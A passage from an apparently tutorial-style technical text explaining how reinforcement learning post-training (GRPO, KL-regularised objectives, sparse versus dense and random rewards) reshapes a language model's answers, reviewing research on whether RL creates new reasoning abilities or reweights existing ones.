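The inner sum is the SFT update for answer $i$, so RL here amounts to SFT on the model's own answers, each multiplied by a weight that can be negative.

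If one of eight answers is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The right answer gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38.

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

When all eight answers fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, 34% of its groups of eight contain at least one success. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 0.8% do. Over ten passes on the same prompt, the chance of at least one success rises to 98% and 8% respectively, if the success rate stays the same.

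PPO, the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, usually trains a second network, called a critic, to predict how well an unfinished answer will score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that GRPO compares answers within a group and needs no learned critic. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes GRPO as a variant of PPO that uses less memory and trains more stably.

Suppose the group for the four-answer maths prompt contains seven copies of A, which is wrong, and one of C, which is right and well explained. With one adjustable score per answer and a step size of 1, as in the earlier SFT example, the update raises C's score by 0.33 and lowers A's by 0.33.

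| Answer | Before | After SFT on C | After RL on seven A and one C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong | 0.700 | 0.519 | 0.612 |
| B: right but terse | 0.250 | 0.291 | 0.304 |
| C: right and well explained | 0.049 | 0.189 | 0.083 |
| D: right, by a rare method | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 |

SFT raises C's score more in one step than RL does, but it also lowers the scores of B and D. RL lowers A's score because A failed, and doesn't change the scores of B and D because the model didn't sample them. RL would raise their scores as soon as the model sampled them.

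Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a long solution contains twenty sound steps and one slip, the update makes every step less likely. The sound steps become likely again only because they also appear in successful answers, so identifying which step mattered takes many samples.

Engineers often make several updates from one batch of answers, so PPO and GRPO also *clip* the update. Once a token's probability has moved a set distance from its value at sampling time, that token no longer contributes to updates that would move it further in the same direction.

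### Where the updates lead

The usual RL objective, as in InstructGPT, is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the model before RL. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive the distribution that maximises it. For one prompt, let $p_0(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ before training and $q(y)$ its probability afterwards. The task is to maximise

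$$\sum_y q(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

while keeping the probabilities $q(y)$ summing to one. A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ enforces that condition. Setting the derivative with respect to each $q(y)$ to zero gives

$$r(y) - \beta\ln\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)} - \beta - \lambda = 0$$

and solving for $q(y)$ gives

$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The new probability is proportional to the old one times an exponential of the reward. With $\beta = 0.25$, a right answer's probability is multiplied by $e^4$, about 54.6, before the division by $Z$:

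| Answer | Before | Reward | Before × $e^{r/\beta}$ | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | 4.1% |
| B | 0.250 | 1 | 13.65 | 79.9% |
| C | 0.049 | 1 | 2.68 | 15.7% |
| D | 0.001 | 1 | 0.055 | 0.3% |

The model is now right 96% of the time instead of 30%. B, C and D all received the same reward, so their relative odds have not changed, and B is still about five times as likely as C. A verifier that checks only the result therefore does not improve the quality of the explanation. For C to become more likely than B, its reward would have to exceed B's by more than $\beta\ln 5.1$, or about 0.41.

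Training may not reach this optimum. In the one-score-per-answer example, B's score at first rises about five times as fast as C's, because the model samples B five times as often. The KL penalty eventually restores the original odds. If there is no penalty, or training stops early, B tends to take probability away from the other right answers.

If $p_0(y)$ is exactly zero, $q(y)$ is zero whatever the reward. But as Li and Liu point out, a softmax gives many strings of tokens a non-zero probability, so the practical limit is the number of answers we can sample. With $\beta = 0.04$, the optimal policy gives the ten-digit serial number 88% of the time, but training cannot find that policy until the model has written the number at least once by chance.

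### How the cost grows as successes become rarer

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove how the cost depends on the base model. In their setting, each prompt has one right answer and the reward is 1 only if the whole answer matches it. On prompts where the base model succeeds with probability $\alpha$, a simple RL method can raise the success rate to $1-\varepsilon$ with about

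$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

reward checks, ignoring logarithmic factors. The margin $\gamma$ measures how clearly the model's internal features separate the right next token from the wrong ones. When $\alpha$ falls from 5% to 0.1%, the $1/\alpha$ term grows from 20 to 1,000.

If the base model does no better than guess among $k$ tokens at each of $N$ positions, $\alpha$ is $k^{-N}$, and the number of checks needed grows exponentially with the length of the answer. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm that uses the base model and whole-answer rewards can do substantially better. If the base model has almost no chance of answering 5% of prompts correctly, RL can bring the overall error down to about 5% with a reasonable number of checks, but reducing it further may take exponentially many.

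The barrier disappears if a grader can check the answer after every token. The worst-case number of checks is then roughly proportional to $N \times k$ instead of $k^N$, which for the serial number means 100 checks instead of ten billion. Instead of having to produce a complete right answer, the base model only needs a reasonable chance of continuing a right beginning correctly.

In a simulation with answers 128 tokens long, the base model's success rate was below $10^{-12}$ on 4 of 32 prompt types. RL with whole-answer rewards improved none of the four, while step-by-step rewards raised their average success rate.

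The proof assumes a perfect step checker and a simplified model that trains only the last layer on fixed features. A real network can change its features, and practice on easier prompts may raise $\alpha$ on harder ones, so the worst case need not occur. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu compared Qwen3-8B before and after post-training, with 64 answers per maths problem, and found that neither version got any right answers on the hardest problems. But a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 50% chance of getting no right answer in 64, so this is weak evidence that the post-trained model can't solve those problems.

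### Rewards for partial progress

A reward that arrives only for complete success is called *sparse*, and one that also gives credit for getting closer is *dense*. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested both by training models to produce one exact film quotation. With the sparse reward, the results depended heavily on how often the model already gave the quotation:

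| Model | Before RL | After RL with a sparse reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The models differ in more than their starting rates, but Clay and colleagues also changed the starting rate directly. Sparse RL reached 98.7% after they used SFT to raise the starting rate to 14% in Qwen3-1.7B, but RL achieved nothing after they trained the quotation out of the model.

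They then gave the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B a dense reward based on *edit distance*, the number of character changes needed to turn its answer into the quotation. Its success rate rose from about 0.5% to nearly 50%. They write that sparse RL had failed entirely on this model, but their own results include the 10.0% success rate shown in the table. The version that already knew the quotation well produced fewer exact matches with the dense reward than with the sparse one, probably because near misses earned almost as much reward as exact matches. This is a small case of the over-optimisation that affects reward models.

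Clay and colleagues repeated the test on one problem from the AIME 2025 competition, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers between −100 and 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The equation factors into two lines, which contain 67 and 51 of these points and share one, so the answer is 117. Training with a sparse reward raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's success rate from 3.9% to 10.2%. When another model gave partial credit for five steps of the solution, the success rate rose to 92.2%.

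Clay and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that RL can only make existing answers more common. The experiment shows that dense rewards can help a model improve when training with sparse rewards stalls. It is weaker evidence that RL can create new abilities, because a model with a 0.5% success rate already succeeds about once in 200 samples. In the harder case, where they had trained the right answer out of the model, dense rewards raised partial credit but the model still never got the answer right. They also trained and tested on the same single problem, using a grader that had access to the solution. A developer with that much information could usually write a demonstration.

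### What RL repairs that SFT leaves

RL is best suited to tasks the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, because the model already writes both good answers to reinforce and bad ones to suppress. SFT on outside demonstrations doesn't use the model's own failures and may pull it towards an unfamiliar way of working. SFT on the model's own right answers is closer to RL, and Li and Liu argue that it is the fairer comparison with RL. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, most of RL's advantage disappeared once SFT had as many correct answers to learn from as RL did.

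RL also trains the model on text that contains its own mistakes, which clean demonstrations leave out. When the model corrects a mistake and gets the right answer, the update reinforces the correction. It also reinforces the mistake, since all tokens in the answer share one advantage, but mistakes should still become rarer because answers that contain them fail more often.

Li and Liu acknowledge that RL has an advantage when behaviour is easier to check than to demonstrate, especially in mathematics and programming. For example, a test suite can check whether a program runs in under a second, even if nobody on the team knows how to write one that fast. With SFT, somebody would have to write or find that program first.

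RL still probably won't fix faults that don't affect the reward, and it will probably reinforce wrong reasoning that often ends in the right number.

### Sharpening the base model without training

If RL mainly concentrates probability on answers the base model already favours, a better sampling method might give similar results without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this by raising each answer's probability to the fourth power and rescaling, which made probable answers much more probable. The method uses no rewards or verifier.

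Raising the probabilities of whole answers to a power is different from lowering the sampling temperature, which sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Suppose a model writes two-token answers and gives "ab" 40% of the time, "ba" 30% and "bb" 30%. The most likely answer is "ab", but the most likely first token is "b", at 60%. Raising each answer's probability to the fourth power and renormalizing gives "ab" 61% of the time. Sampling at a temperature of one quarter gives "ab" only 16% of the time, because it sharpens the choice of first token without accounting for how the probability of "b" is split between two answers.

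There are too many possible answers to list them all and rescale their probabilities, so Karan and Du approximate the result. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then rewrites everything from a random position in the text so far. Either the old or the new version is kept at random, with odds based on their probabilities under the base model. The model repeats this ten times before writing the next block. It generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

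The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics (MATH500), Codex's 164 programming problems (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Sharpened sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| GRPO on maths problems | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

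On mathematics, sharpened sampling gave 87% of RL's improvement, and low temperature alone gave two-thirds. So most of what this RL run achieved was available from the base model with extra computation. Sharpened sampling did better than RL on programming, but the RL run had trained only on mathematics. The comparison on another model, Phi-3.5-mini, provides little evidence, because RL raised its maths score by less than a point and lowered its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%. All the models were small and the RL runs were modest, so these results may not apply to the much longer runs used to train current reasoning models.

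Sharpening can also make a model worse. On the four-answer prompt, raising the probabilities to the fourth power makes the model give the wrong answer A 98.4% of the time and cuts the chance of a right answer from 30% to 1.6%. RL with a verifier raises that chance from 30% to 96%. Both methods make the base model's most probable answer more likely when it is right, so problems where it is wrong are the useful test of what a reward contributes.

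### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with randomly assigned rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points.

The reweighting formula predicts no improvement from random rewards. If a coin toss decides each reward, every answer has the same average reward, so $e^{r/\beta}$ is the same for all of them and the best policy is the starting policy. Individual runs can still drift, because each update reinforces whichever answers happened to be rewarded. The gains must therefore come from the base model, the prompts, the details of the algorithm or the way the test measures progress.

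*Spurious Rewards* attributes the improvement from random rewards to a bias in GRPO that amplifies habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often writes out maths solutions in the style of Python code, without running it, and does better on the problems where it uses this style. Training with random rewards made this habit more common. Llama and OLMo models did not show the same improvement.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy verifiers, gives two other explanations. One is contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, so Qwen had probably seen many of them before. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this by hypothesizing that random rewards switch the model from reasoning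 to recalling stored answers.

The other explanation is that the clipping bias is too small to matter and stronger models improve because random rewards fall on right answers more often. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the answers are. Karan and Du's results fit this well. On the same model and much the same test, sampling at low temperature, with no training, raised the score by 19.4 points, nearly as much as random rewards did. So training on random rewards may have done little more than make the model's answers less varied.

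The size of a gain also depends on the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise several RL papers, including this one, for the baselines they used to measure their gains. They argue that if RL improves reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the untrained one given worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

Later experiments have made the contrast between model families less sharp. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two OLMo-2 checkpoints, one from the end of pre-training and one from early in mid-training. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, which rules out leaked test answers. Both checkpoints trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. On answers from the pre-training checkpoint, the mid-training checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but its average gain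 was only 4.5 points, nearly all of it from that run. On its own answers, the mid-training checkpoint had a more solid average gain of 13.7 points. The pre-training checkpoint gained 2.9 points or less on average from either set.

Picking the best of 16 runs by test score uses the right answers even if the rewards did not, so the averages are better evidence. They suggest that mid-training made the model much easier to improve. Mao and colleagues also found two checkpoints that both scored 3.5% but reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs after RL with correct rewards. So a model's current success rate does not fully predict how much it will gain from RL.

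Random rewards can also do serious damage. Clay and colleagues used them to train an OLMo 3 model on 100 maths prompts, and its accuracy on school-level maths problems fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge hardly changed. With 10,000 mixed prompts, all its scores collapsed. Qwen2.5-Math improved when trained on 100 maths prompts but gained little or got worse when trained on 10,000 chat prompts. The maths sets were both narrower and much smaller, so these experiments don't separate the effect of prompt variety from the effect of repetition.

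These results make a random-reward run a useful control when testing a new reward. If the random reward gives similar gains, those gains are not evidence that the new reward teaches the model anything. *Checking the Checkers* warns that any reward can look useful on benchmarks older than the model.

### Supervised fine-tuning as reweighting

Li and Liu argue that SFT reweights the base model just as RL does. They borrow the idea of *free energy* from physics, where a system settles into a balance between low energy and high disorder. In their version, training minimises

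$$\sum_y q(y)E(y) + \beta\sum_y q(y)\ln\frac{q(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

For RL, the energy $E(y)$ is the negative of the reward, which gives the RL objective with its sign reversed. For SFT, they ask what energy would make the demonstrations the best possible outcome. If $p_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of demonstrated answers, the solution is

$$E_{\text{SFT}}(y) = -\beta\ln\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

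Putting this into the reweighting formula cancels $p_0$ and leaves $p_{\text{demo}}$. SFT therefore has the same optimum as RL with a reward of $\beta\ln(p_{\text{demo}}/p_0)$.

The mathematics is right, but the same steps would turn any target distribution into a reweighting, provided that $p_0$ is positive wherever the target is. Calling a training method "reweighting" therefore implies no limit on what it can teach. Li and Liu acknowledge that real SFT never constructs this energy. They use the result to argue that we cannot tell from the label, SFT or RL, whether training made an existing ability more reliable (*elicitation*) or made a new one attainable (*creation*).

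If every demonstration gives the serial number, SFT behaves as though that answer had a reward of $0.25\ln 10^{10}$, about 5.8, when $\beta$ is 0.25. In RL, a verifier would give that answer a reward of 1, and only after the model had written it.

Li and Liu distinguish elicitation from creation by what they call *accessible support*, which is close to effective support as defined earlier. An answer that appears when the base model samples more is in the "tail", and making it common is elicitation. An answer behind a "barrier" requires a chain of improbable steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes. Reaching it requires changing how the model generates answers, for example through search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps.

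By this standard, the film quotation that Clay and colleagues taught Qwen3-1.7B was in the tail, so the dense reward elicited it.

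## Can reinforcement learning reach answers the base model never gives?

Qwen3-1.7B could already produce the film quotation before RL. It is harder to tell whether RL can enable a model to solve problems that the base model fails in any practical number of samples. Researchers usually test this by comparing pass@k before and after RL. If RL only makes accessible answers more common, the RL model's lead should shrink as $k$ grows, because the base model finds the same answers when sampled more times.

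The base model can even overtake the trained one. Take an invented test with two problems:

| | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | pass@1 | pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0.01% | 45% | 51% |

In this example, RL has quadrupled pass@1, but it has also made a solution that used to appear once in 50 samples so rare that it will almost certainly not appear in 128.

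### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. For mathematics, they compared Llama-3.1-8B and four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions of the same models trained by RL with a verifier. They drew up to 1,024 answers per problem from each model, using the same prompts and sampling settings. For programming and images, where RL on a raw base model tends to be unstable, they started from models that already had some post-training.

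The RL-trained models scored higher with one sample per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a benchmark of 272 maths and science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points, or about 24 questions, with 128 samples per problem. On AIME 2024, an RL-trained model's initial lead of nearly 30 points also disappeared as the number of samples increased.

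The RL-trained models solved almost no problems that their starting models had not also solved. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained version solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and measured it along the way. All figures are percentages.

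| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The drop in pass@256 was slight at first and became clear only after long training on a small problem set. At step 150, pass@256 had dropped by less than a point. In a separate comparison, three of the six RL algorithms finished slightly above the base model on new problems. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. On new problems, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points over the same period and pass@256 fell by 4.4. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps amount to about 29 passes over the same 2,000 problems, so the later training may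 partly have taught the model those particular problems.

Simple changes to training or sampling did not remove the base model's lead at large $k$. Sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 during training raised pass@k slightly. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's helped a little, so lost variety explains only part of the gap.

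To find out whether the trained model reasons in ways the base model does not, Yue and colleagues measured the *perplexity* of its answers under the base model:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. Perplexity is 1 if the base model gives every token a probability of 1, and rises as the tokens become less probable. For two AIME problems, each model wrote 16 answers. The perplexity of the RL-trained model's answers under the base model fell in the lower part of the range for the base model's own answers, so they resemble answers the base model tends to give.

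Two problems are a small sample for measuring perplexity, and an average over tokens can hide one decisive step. If the base model gives a single token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only 1.4%, yet the base model would almost never write the answer. Low perplexity is good evidence that RL kept the base model's general style of reasoning, but it can't establish that the base model had a realistic chance of producing every step.

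### Longer training on less familiar tasks

One objection is that these RL runs were too short and focused on mathematics and programming, where base models are already strongest. ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu, Diao and colleagues, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. It reported that the trained model could solve some problems that the starting model had failed even with extensive sampling.

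Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested ProRL's models in *The Invisible Leash*. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. For each question, they recorded whether the model solved it at least once before RL and whether it did so after RL, using between 1,024 and 16,384 samples on most tests. The table shows the number of questions with each outcome.

| RL-trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
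|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. ProRL's second version lost 175 and gained 48. Of those gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits ProRL's claim that unfamiliar tasks leave more room for improvement. On three kinds of puzzle, including graph colouring, ProRL's first version kept its lead at every sample count tested.

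On other puzzles, ProRL's lead disappeared or reversed as the models were given more attempts. In a hard version of graph colouring, ProRL was right 96% of the time with one attempt and its starting model 12%, but both solved every problem with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and its starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

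Small counts of gains and losses are hard to interpret because some questions will appear gained or lost by chance, even if training changed nothing. If two models each solve a question once in 1,000 attempts on average, and each gets 1,000 attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the first solves it and a 23% chance that only the second does. Chance produces gains and losses equally, so it cannot explain why losses far outnumber gains, but it does mean that the 48 gains cannot all be counted as new abilities. ProRL's objection is correct insofar as RL sometimes lets a model solve unfamiliar tasks that the base model could not, but Wu and colleagues counted far fewer gains than losses.

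They also compared RL with SFT by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method on the same maths dataset. On Minerva, the RL-trained model scored 40.8% with one attempt per question and the SFT model scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the RL-trained model reached 55.2%, below the base model's 63.2%, while the SFT model reached 66.9%. SFT kept or increased the number of solvable questions on all six benchmarks, while RL reduced it on four. The RL-trained model is therefore the better choice for someone who takes one answer, but the base model may do better if they can check hundreds of candidates.

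### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object to pass@k itself because it counts correct answers reached through wrong reasoning. Such answers become more likely as $k$ grows. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts, and would almost certainly do so in 8,192. RL also makes a model's final answers less varied, as Wu and colleagues found in every comparison they made, so an RL-trained model gets fewer answers right by luck, which would look like a loss of ability.

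One of the solutions that Yue and colleagues print as correct reasoning by the base model contains such a piece of luck. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain things. If that number is $X$, the right equation is

$$900 = 2024 - 905 - 3X$$

which gives $X = 73$. The model chose the right method but added up the numbers wrongly, writing 1924 in place of 2024 and 805 in place of 905. Both totals are 100 too low, so the errors cancel and the result is still 73.

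Wen and colleagues therefore counted a solution only if both the reasoning and the result were right. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with its RL-trained version. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each solution several times, and they checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. The RL-trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts by this measure, although the base model caught up as $k$ grew when only the result had to be right. The 2025 problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so it could not have memorised their solutions.

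This establishes that flawed reasoning accounts for some of the base model's apparent reach on those two competitions. It does not account for everything:

- Yue and colleagues had already checked the reasoning by hand on the hardest problems that each model solved. On a set of school-level maths problems, 24 of the base model's 25 solved problems had at least one sound solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the RL-trained model. On AIME 2024 the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.
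- They found the same crossing curves in programming, where a wrong program rarely passes every test by luck.
- Under the stricter measure, RL still brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because the RL data contained only maths problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva includes physics and less rigid answer formats.

The two AIME competitions have only 30 problems each, and the hand checks covered even fewer, so neither side has settled how much of the base model's lead is due to luck.

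Wen and colleagues also prove that a reward for the final answer alone can favour sound reasoning. Let $p$ be the share of the model's answers with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning gives the right result, $\beta$ the chance that flawed reasoning does, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average GRPO advantage of answers with sound and flawed reasoning is then

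$$\frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\frac{p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

With $p = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.1$, these are about +1.46 and −0.36. Sound reasoning becomes more common whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, and less common when it is smaller. Even when $\alpha$ is larger, the change can be slow. In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model eventually got nearly all the easy training problems right, but a substantial share of those right answers still contained flawed reasoning.

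The theorem is about which of the model's existing answers become more common, so it is compatible with RL just reweighting them. Only the measurements on AIME suggest that RL did more.

### When the pre-training data are known

Nobody outside the companies that built Qwen and Llama knows exactly what data the models were pre-trained on, so it is impossible to say whether a skill that appears after RL was absent before. Some researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on artificial tasks, where they control all the training data.

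Zhang and colleagues pre-trained their arithmetic models on puzzles with 2 to 10 operations, then ran RL on one of four ranges of difficulty.

- On puzzles with 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever the RL data. The base model could already solve nearly all of these if it had enough attempts.
- On puzzles with 11 to 20 operations, RL raised pass@128 when it trained on puzzles with 11 to 14, which the base model sometimes solved. The largest gain was 42%.
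- The gains disappeared when the RL puzzles were too easy or too hard. On puzzles with 17 to 20 operations the base model almost never succeeded, so RL had little to reinforce.

This explains much of the earlier disagreement. Most of the benchmarks on which Yue and colleagues found no gain are ones where base models already score highly given enough attempts, while ProRL's gains came mostly from less familiar puzzles. RL expanded the range of problems the model could solve only when the base model still had room to improve and succeeded often enough on the training problems to earn rewards.

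The model also needed some exposure to the subject before RL. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pre-trained models on puzzles of up to 20 operations in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only on the simplest two-operation puzzles in a second setting, such as teachers in a school. RL then used both settings equally. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pre-training data, RL could not transfer the skill to it. At 1% it could, even for puzzles with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. This shows that simple examples can be enough, but it does not show that a handful would be, since 1% of this model's 10 billion training tokens is 100 million.

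### New steps built from old ones

Besides building longer chains of familiar steps, RL might also produce steps that the model never saw in pre-training. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) tested this in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*.

The researchers invented a language of 20 letters with rules for replacing one letter with several. If a rule turns b into dff, for example, the model may shrink dff back to b. They pre-trained a small model on long chains of single replacements in both directions. In the RL task, the model had to shrink a long string to one particular letter, writing out the string before and after every replacement, within a limit of 256 tokens. The harder problems needed more single replacements than would fit, so the model could solve them only by taking shortcuts.

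A valid shortcut combines several rules in one step. For example, if ae shrinks to c, and bc shrinks to a, then bae can shrink straight to a. The model can also make two unrelated replacements at once. The reward depended only on whether the steps joined up and ended in the right letter, so a shortcut that broke the rules could earn it too. The researchers could check every step afterwards because they had written the rules.

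The table shows how many test problems the pre-trained model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Problems at difficulty 1 fit within the limit, and each higher level needs one more single replacement than the level below it.

| Difficulty | Solved in 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 16 |
| 2 | 3 of 16 |
| 3 | 1 of 16 |
| 4 | 0 of 16 |
| 5 | 0 of 16 |

After RL, the model solved problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts, although it had trained only on levels 1 to 3. At first, RL mainly made single replacements more reliable. Valid shortcuts became common after about 5,000 updates and outnumbered single replacements by about update 12,500. By the end, the model was mostly reusing shortcuts from earlier checkpoints instead of finding new ones.

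The easier problems in the mixture gave the model rewards from the start, and shortcuts it learned on them also worked on harder problems. This is why the result is compatible with Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's proof that learning from whole-answer rewards can take exponentially many attempts.

The pre-trained model failed the hardest problems partly because of the token limit. With a higher limit, it might have solved some of them one replacement at a time. So RL taught the model a shorter method, which was new in that no training document contained it, but every shortcut combined rules the model already knew.

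How the model had practised those rules also mattered. When the pre-training data rarely contained several shrinking steps in a row, RL never produced many shortcuts. Raising the overall number of shrinking steps without making them follow one another more often did not help. The model needed to have seen short sequences of these steps, even though it had never seen a shortcut.

A second experiment used Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model roughly a hundred times larger. The task was to simplify logic circuits by removing one gate at a time, with unfamiliar symbols for the gates. The model learned the symbols and single-gate removals through SFT, then trained with RL. On problems too long for single removals, the SFT model rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After RL, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty, using 16 attempts. Each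 solution contained a valid shortcut.

The shortcuts also worked with new variable names. The model even used one that neither SFT nor RL had required. It replaced "X or (Y exclusive-or Y)" with X, and did so correctly in 7 of 9 circuits. This shortcut works because Y exclusive-or Y is always false, but Qwen3-4B has probably seen the identity in textbooks. The unfamiliar symbols hide it only until the model learns what they mean. The experiment shows that RL can make such shortcuts usable in a larger model, but the small model's results are better evidence that the shortcuts were new.

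### Why failed answers matter

Abdulsalam and colleagues also used SFT to train the small model on its own successes, sampled from the same problems and filtered by the same reward. The model improved faster than with RL at first, then levelled off, with the largest shortfall on the hardest problems. It tried many shortcuts, but most of them broke the rules.

Suppose two of eight answers to a problem succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one of the two successes and five of the six failures. SFT trains only on the successes, so it teaches the model to use the shortcut half the time. It discards the five failures that are evidence against the shortcut.

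GRPO uses all eight. For any feature of an answer, the net push on it is proportional to

$$\frac{k^+}{n} - \frac{k^-}{G-n}$$

where $G$ is the number of answers, $n$ the number of successes, and $k^+$ and $k^-$ the numbers of successes and failures that contain the feature. This comes from adding up the advantages of every answer with the feature. For the invalid shortcut it is $1/2 - 5/6$, or −0.33, so GRPO makes it less common. A valid shortcut that appears in both successes and one failure gets $2/2 - 1/6$, or +0.83.

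Neither GRPO nor fine-tuning on successful answers identifies which step caused a success, but GRPO gets indirect evidence by comparing successes with failures on the same problem. The failures matter mainly because samples are limited. With unlimited fresh answers, fine-tuning on the successes alone would move the model in the same average direction as GRPO on a given problem, since making some answers more likely makes the others less likely. With only eight answers, fine-tuning on the few successes also reinforces any bad steps they happen to contain. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives more weight to problems where success is rare and may contribute to its lead on the hard ones.

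SFT came much closer to RL in Hou and colleagues' experiments, but they used ordinary reasoning benchmarks, where the model mostly needed to do familiar things more reliably. The gap may be larger when the model has to find new combinations, because its early successes then contain many invalid steps.

### Does RL teach a model to combine skills?

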